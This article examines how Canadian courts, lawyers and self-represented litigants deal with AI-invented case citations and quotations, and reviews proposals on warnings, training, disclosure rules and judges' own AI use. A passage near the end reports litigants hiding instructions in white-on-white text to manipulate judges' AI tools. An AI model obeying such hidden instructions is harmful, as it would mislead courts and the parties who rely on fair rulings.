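In most of her proposals, Salyzyn assumes that litigants do not know the risks. She wants courts and tribunals to put prominent, specific warnings wherever people file documents, online or in person. The warnings should cover evidence as well as case law.

Existing rules often require a declaration instead. Ontario, for example, requires parties to certify that every case in a factum is authentic. Macintosh Zheng points out that people who have never heard of hallucinations will sign the certificate in good faith. If it warned them that chatbots invent cases, they would at least know what to look for, although they would read the warning after they had built their argument. The warning would have made no difference to the Quebec man, who already knew that chatbots invent cases.

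Salyzyn wants written decisions about these errors published, as she does when lawyers make them. Publication draws attention to the person who made the mistake, so she asks adjudicators to write thoughtfully and explain the problem for others. *Geismayr* is a good model. It names the couple, but Mennie deals with Copilot in two short paragraphs and does not scold them. Few people preparing their first case read tribunal decisions, though, so the lesson probably reaches them only if journalists report it. Salyzyn also asks the press for stories that cover both the benefits and the limits of AI.

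She thinks adjudicators also need training, and that it must be ongoing because the technology keeps changing. She also wants research into which litigants use AI, which tools they use and for what, so that public education can reach the right people. Marie-Anne Paquette, the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, told Mach that her court's observations are "necessarily impressionistic", since no one can confirm which filings involved AI.

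Salyzyn's most expensive proposal is to develop more AI tools for people without lawyers, which she thinks would probably need significant public money. An inventory from June 2025 listed 638 legal products that used generative AI, but most were for lawyers, often those with the wealthiest clients. One exception is Beagle+, a legal information chatbot from the non-profit People's Law School. Salyzyn doubts that many such tools could cover their own costs. She also thinks that simpler automation could help a lot, and that technology alone won't fix access to justice.

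Ward wants courts to oversee such a tool, with strict limits on what it does, instead of punishing people for using unreliable ones. He notes that the Federal Court of Appeal already has a chatbot that answers its staff's questions about procedure, while the public gets warnings. A court's tool could safely explain deadlines and forms. But Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice told Mach that self-represented litigants most need to know whether their position is correct. If a court's chatbot answered that question, the court would be advising one side in a dispute it had to decide.

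### One standard for everyone

In *Reddy*, the Alberta Court of Appeal warned both "counsel and self-represented litigants" not to expect leniency, according to the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026). *Using Generative AI in court a penny wise a pound foolish* describes a similar ruling in *T.B. v. K.M.*, where a man said he had not prepared his own brief. The judge held the man responsible for its accuracy and said that, like a lawyer, he must not mislead the court.

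This protects opponents, who have to check the citations whoever filed them. Without a costs order, Halton would have paid for exposing Rewa's fake cases. In a family dispute, the other side may be a former spouse with no more money than the person who used the chatbot.

AI filings also add to judges' work. Hinkley said that reading self-represented litigants' materials "used to be one job" and is now two, because he must also check whether the authorities exist and support the argument. In August 2025, Salyzyn had not heard of courts facing a surge in new claims, although some tribunals were receiving much longer submissions. By October 2026, she told Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, that she was hearing from judges and tribunal members that AI was causing "a significant new burden on their workload". Paquette said, however, that many filings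 are clearer and better organised than they were a few years ago, and called this "not a trivial benefit".

Holding lawyers and self-represented litigants to the same standard is harder on people who cannot afford a lawyer. Every lawyer learns to check that a cited case exists, but a self-represented litigant may not know to do this, or how to tell whether a real case supports the argument. In Law360 Canada's *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*, Leitch said that lawyers who file hallucinated cases have "less excuse".

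Many Canadian judges seem to apply the same duty to everyone but vary the consequences according to what people knew and how they responded. That approach fits both *Geismayr* and *Halton*, but judges apply it unevenly. The Alberta mother had to pay $500 despite her honesty. Months later, three self-represented people in the same court cited invented cases under the citation numbers of real ones, and the judge cautioned them but imposed no penalty.

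Macintosh Zheng thinks courts are focusing on the wrong people. In National Magazine, he objects that lawyers, litigants and judges have all had to answer for fake cases, while no one has asked "a single question" of the companies whose products generate them. He compares their usual disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", to fine print. Zheng is building a citation-checking tool, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. But his argument has some technical support, since Kalai and colleagues' work on scoring suggests that developers could reduce how often their models guess.

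However, a judge hearing a parenting dispute has only the parents in front of her, so the questions would have to come from a legislature, a regulator or a lawsuit against an AI company. Macintosh Zheng does not say which he would prefer. Salyzyn's August 2025 proposals include no requirements for the companies that make general chatbots.

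## Why does Salyzyn say that telling lawyers to verify is not enough?

Salyzyn argues that telling lawyers to verify what AI gives them, advice she nicknamed "add human and stir", does not address why people fail to do it. In her June 2025 Slaw column, she said she had "no quibble" with the advice itself and called reading a case before citing it "the most basic of lawyering stuff". Canadian courts had been issuing warnings about AI since 2023, but fake cases continued to appear.

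### Why people skip the check

Salyzyn blames sloppiness for the fake cases, but she thinks AI tools make that sloppiness more likely because they are "deceptive, unpredictable and easy to access".

AI-generated text misleads mostly through its polish, which readers used to take as a sign of careful work. Some judges no longer see it that way. Justice Masuhara, who decided *Zhang v. Chen*, said in National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* that a very polished filing from a self-represented litigant can be a "yellow flag". According to Vernier (2026) in *L'IA et les tribunaux*, Quebec's Chief Justice Paquette has described filings that are better looking, longer and riddled with false citations.

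The tools are unpredictable because a single answer can contain both correct and invented citations. Salyzyn argues that in some ways "the better the technology gets, the riskier it gets", since each accurate answer makes the user more confident in the next. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. If a tool invents a quarter of its citations, a lawyer who checks ten of them has about a 94 percent chance of finding a fake. If it invents one in a hundred, ten checks will find nothing about 90 percent of the time, and the lawyer may reasonably conclude that it is reliable. But a factum with 30 citations from that tool has about a one in four chance of containing a fake. The better tool is more dangerous overall only if people cut back on checking faster than errors decline, and Salyzyn offers no measurements of that.

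The price of AI research tools used to be a safeguard. Before ChatGPT, lawyers had to buy them, and Salyzyn presumes that people who spent that much money learned something about the product. A free chatbot requires no such commitment. To a lawyer who is short of time, as Jisuh Lee was in *Ko v. Li*, it looks like what Salyzyn calls an "EASY" button.

### Verification drift

Salyzyn's most specific explanation comes from Armin Alimardani, who studied students' use of generative AI. Some of them did not follow instructions on responsible use even after training and feedback. Alimardani suggested that they had experienced "verification drift". In his account, users start out cautious because they know that AI makes things up. As they work with the material, they come to trust it because it sounds authoritative and mixes accurate details with the errors, so checking seems less necessary.

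Alimardani presented this only as "one possible explanation". Students might also skip checks because they are busy or do not care much about the assignment. Drift also does not fit the best-known Canadian cases. Chong Ke and Lee both said they had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases, so they had no habit of checking its output in the first place. Drift is more plausible when lawyers have heard the warnings, as more of them do every year.

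### When the case is real

A lawyer who checks only that a case exists can miss subtle legal errors, which Salyzyn warned about in Slaw's *Canadian Courts and Generative AI*. Her example is a tool that replaces "reasonable" with "fair", a change few readers would notice in ordinary writing. In a negligence case, however, a court asks whether the defendant took as much care as a reasonable person would have. A "fair person" could be honest and even-handed but still careless, so a court using that test might reach a different result. Salyzyn said she had come across subtle errors herself, even in tools designed for legal research.

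Four checks, in order of effort, show how different errors get through. They are an illustration and not a procedure that Salyzyn has proposed.

| Check | Error it catches | Canadian example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A wholly invented case | Both cases in *Zhang v. Chen* |
| Does the name match the citation? | An invented case under a real decision's number | The cases that three self-represented people cited in Alberta |
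| Are the quoted words in the decision? | A made-up or altered quotation | *Kapahi v. Elite* |
| Does the decision support the point? | A real case cited for something it does not say | The fourth case in *Ko v. Li*, which had reached the opposite conclusion |

The factum in *Kapahi* would have passed the first two checks. Khalid Parvaiz, an Ontario lawyer, represented clients who were trying to change an order enforcing an arbitration ruling against them. His reply factum contained seven quotations that Justice Myers, who also heard *Ko v. Li*, could not find in the decisions cited for them. One, on respect for arbitrators' decisions, was attributed to *Sattva*, a leading Supreme Court of Canada case. The footnote cited *Sattva* correctly, but Myers (2026) wrote in *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc.* that the quotation was "wholly made up". Another quotation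 began with a sentence close to one in the real decision and then continued with invented text. None of the footnotes gave a paragraph number to show a reader where to look.

Myers wrote that the case "may involve the next generation of AI hallucinations". He suggested that a lawyer might have confirmed that each case was real without reading it to look for the quotation, but he did not find that this had happened. Parvaiz denied using AI and blamed carelessness and misreading, but Myers could not see how either would produce seven quotations that happened to support the argument. He reasoned that Parvaiz had either used AI and been untruthful about it or made up the quotations himself. In March 2026 Myers referred the matter to the Law Society of Ontario. Whichever explanation is true, checking that the cases existed would not have exposed the false quotations.

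In another Ontario case, *RSR v. Bonnechere*, neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge could find a quotation attributed to the Court of Appeal. Cook (2026) reports in *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* that the lawyer who filed it confirmed that certain cases in his factum existed, but admitted he had not read them to verify their contents. He had also left out the signed statement that Ontario requires about the authenticity of the authorities, and the judge found the omission deliberate. Parvaiz's reply factum also lacked this statement. But a lawyer who had checked only that the cases existed might have signed one in good faith.

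The third check catches "fair person" if the phrase is inside quotation marks. If the tool has paraphrased the test, only someone who reads and understands the decision will notice the error. Doing all four checks will not reveal a contrary case that the tool left out.

Of the 28 decisions on other kinds of AI misuse that Tom Macintosh Zheng described in Slaw, 25 involved self-represented litigants and 20 came from tribunals. In one, a party quoted paragraph 150 of a decision with only 124 paragraphs. He has found far more decisions on fake cases. Subtle errors may still be more common than these counts indicate, because a judge can discover a fake case with one search but has to read the decision to find a false paraphrase. Masuhara now asks for the full text of the decisions people rely on, which at least lets him check the actual wording.

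### Remedies for the profession

Salyzyn recommends office policies and contract terms to firms. She also wants law societies and bar associations to keep publicising their guidance and to offer free or low-cost training. The law societies of Ontario and Alberta publish advice on writing an AI policy.

Training should help lawyers who do not know that chatbots invent cases. It may do less to prevent verification drift, since Alimardani's students had been trained. Salyzyn seems aware of this, because she also asks for a better understanding of how lawyers come to trust these tools. A policy that made checking routine could help more, for example by requiring a second person to compare every quotation with the original. But Lee and Parvaiz both practised alone, and many sole practitioners have no one to ask.

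### Should lawyers have to disclose AI use?

Some courts have tried disclosure instead. In June 2023, the Manitoba Court of King's Bench and the Supreme Court of Yukon issued practice directions (published instructions to people who appear before a court) that required lawyers and litigants to explain how they had used AI.

Salyzyn criticised both practice directions that summer. She told Law360 Canada that "artificial intelligence" could cover legal databases and grammar software, and that it was unclear how much people had to explain. She also asked why it was "the courts' business" how someone had produced the wording of a submission. If courts were worried about fake cases, she said, they could check the citations, as they have to do anyway before relying on them. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo, shared the worry about vague rules but replied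 that courts "can't be expected to check every single citation". Grossman preferred notices reminding people to verify their work.

Salyzyn was right about how broad the rules are, especially now that AI is built into ordinary office software. Grossman has the better argument on workload, and Salyzyn later listed wasted court time among the harms of fake cases. Her more recent columns are less critical of court notices. In June 2025, she counted them among the warnings that not every lawyer had heard.

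Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, polled 51 courts and counted 21 with guidelines on AI use for lawyers and litigants. Most of the 21 do not require routine disclosure, but the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia, the Manitoba and Yukon courts and the Federal Court do. The Provincial Court of British Columbia requires people to disclose AI use only if a judge asks. Alberta's three courts ask for caution, credible sources and a "human in the loop". The Court of Québec, in its *Notice to the legal community and the public*, only "invites" people to be careful. In January 2026, Saskatchewan's Court of King's Bench made whoever files a document responsible for its accuracy, which is closer to what Salyzyn and Grossman wanted. In June 2026, Yukon's Supreme Court kept its disclosure rule and added conditions on AI use, with costs for people who ignore them.

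A disclosure rule depends on lawyers being honest about their use of AI. Such a rule did not prevent the errors in *Hussein v. Canada*, although it gave the judge grounds to treat the lawyer's silence as concealment. Myers would also have learned nothing about *Kapahi* from a disclosure rule, since the lawyer in that case denied using AI at all.

### Two objections

In January 2026, Slaw's *The Real Problem in Hallucination Cases Is Not the Failure to Verify* argued that courts and law societies were focusing on the wrong fault. The columnist, a self-described "heavy user of AI", thinks that lawyers risk breaching their duty of competence whenever AI writes a substantial draft of a court submission, even if they verify every citation. If the draft is built on fake cases, replacing them with real ones does not help, because the arguments no longer match the authorities. Specialised legal tools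 link to real cases but often misstate what those cases decided. Writing a prompt that captures everything important about a dispute would take as much thought as writing the argument. The columnist makes an exception for routine documents and recommends AI for research.

Salyzyn shares the columnist's concern about misstated cases, but they disagree about whether good checking could ever be enough. She considers verification necessary and wants to know why people don't do it, while the columnist thinks a fully verified AI draft may still be incompetent work. The columnist's point about replacing fake cases is persuasive, but the rest of the argument is weaker because it relies largely on one person's experiments with tools that keep changing. The duty is also to meet the standard of a competent lawyer, which a draft can do without being the best the lawyer could have written. A lawyer who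 reads every authority and rewrites the argument to fit has probably met that standard, although one reader commented that this takes far longer than starting from scratch.

Adam Goldenberg, a litigation partner at McCarthy Tétrault, has a different objection to AI guidelines. He told Mach in May 2026 that most of them only repeat what lawyers already know. He thinks such reminders help self-represented litigants but should not be necessary for lawyers, who ought to find it "intuitive" that they cannot file unreviewed documents citing cases that do not exist. He also pointed out that such filings are a tiny minority of cases.

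Salyzyn agrees that the duty is basic, but she wants the warnings broadcast "loudly and regularly" because some lawyers have missed them. Goldenberg is much closer to Salyzyn on causes. He blames fatigue, overwork and tight budgets in workplaces "without sufficient controls", and his first instinct towards lawyers who make these mistakes is "some grace". These causes are reasons to change how lawyers work, which the workplace policies Salyzyn recommends are also meant to do. In the same article, Maya Medeiros of Norton Rose Fulbright asked what standard of verification lawyers must meet. This is not fully settled by the old duties, which require lawyers to represent the law accurately but are less clear about how far they may rely on a research tool's summary of a long decision.

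### Judges who use AI

Salyzyn ended her June 2025 column by calling for some "judicial hyper-vigilance" about what lawyers and litigants file, because subtle errors are so easy to miss. She has since written more about the AI that judges use themselves.

In *Shadow AI*, published in Slaw in August 2026, Salyzyn discussed judges who use tools that their courts have not approved. She cited a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 83 percent of the judges who used AI had found free or commercial tools on their own. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several of its judges were using AI personally and without oversight as early as 2024. The court then gave 22 volunteers approved tools that could not browse the web. Mach reports fewer than ten documented hallucinations in 893 sessions, though the judges were not allowed to use the tools to draft rulings.

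Unapproved tools can leak confidential information, and litigants can manipulate them with hidden instructions. A Brazilian court fined two lawyers for trying this with white text on a white background. Salyzyn wants every court to have a policy that forbids unapproved tools. Because some judges or staff will ignore the policy, she also suggests that someone independent proofread finished judgments for false citations and quotations.

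Her larger proposal, set out in Slaw's *Towards Transparency* in spring 2026, is a public register of how courts use AI. She modelled it on a federal government register that then had 409 entries. A university or non-profit organisation could host it, courts would contribute voluntarily, and chief justices would collect information about individual judges. She answered the objection that disclosure might scare judges away from AI by saying that sharing good examples could equally encourage them, and that discouraging risky uses would be no loss. A harder problem is that judges who use AI against their court's rules are unlikely to report it, and Salyzyn concedes that a voluntary register might be incomplete.

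Salyzyn was sceptical when courts asked lawyers to disclose their use of AI, but she now wants courts to disclose theirs. These positions are compatible because the other side can check a lawyer's factum before the judge rules, whereas a judgment takes effect and correcting it may require an appeal.

In September 2026, Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines for judges on using AI. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reported that judges may use AI to revise or translate text they have already written, but not to assess evidence or draft the reasoning in a decision. They also remain responsible for every authority they cite. The text posted by the Court of Québec describes the guidelines as recommendations. They do not require judges to disclose that they used AI. The lawyer Kyla Lee criticised this gap in *What Happens If a Judge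 Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026).

In June 2025, Salyzyn said she knew of no reported decision in which a judge had inadvertently relied on a fictitious authority. Two months later, a Quebec arbitrator dismissed a claim against the province's health agency in a ruling that cited three non-existent court cases, a non-existent arbitration ruling and a fake academic article, according to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*. The Superior Court of Québec (2026) annulled the ruling in April. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) calls the court's judgment the first Canadian decision to address a decision-maker's use of AI. The case does not contradict Salyzyn's statement, because the ruling came from an arbitrator, not a judge.

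Salyzyn's 2025 statement that there was no known Canadian example of a judge relying on fictitious authorities may no longer hold after another Quebec case. In March 2026, La Presse reported that a Superior Court judgment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case cited case law that did not exist. The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada cases. No one has confirmed that the judge used AI, and Salyzyn called it a case of "suspected misuse". But her 2025 statement was about fictitious authorities from any source, so if the appeal court finds that the judge relied on cases that do not exist, this will be the first known Canadian example even if AI was not involved.
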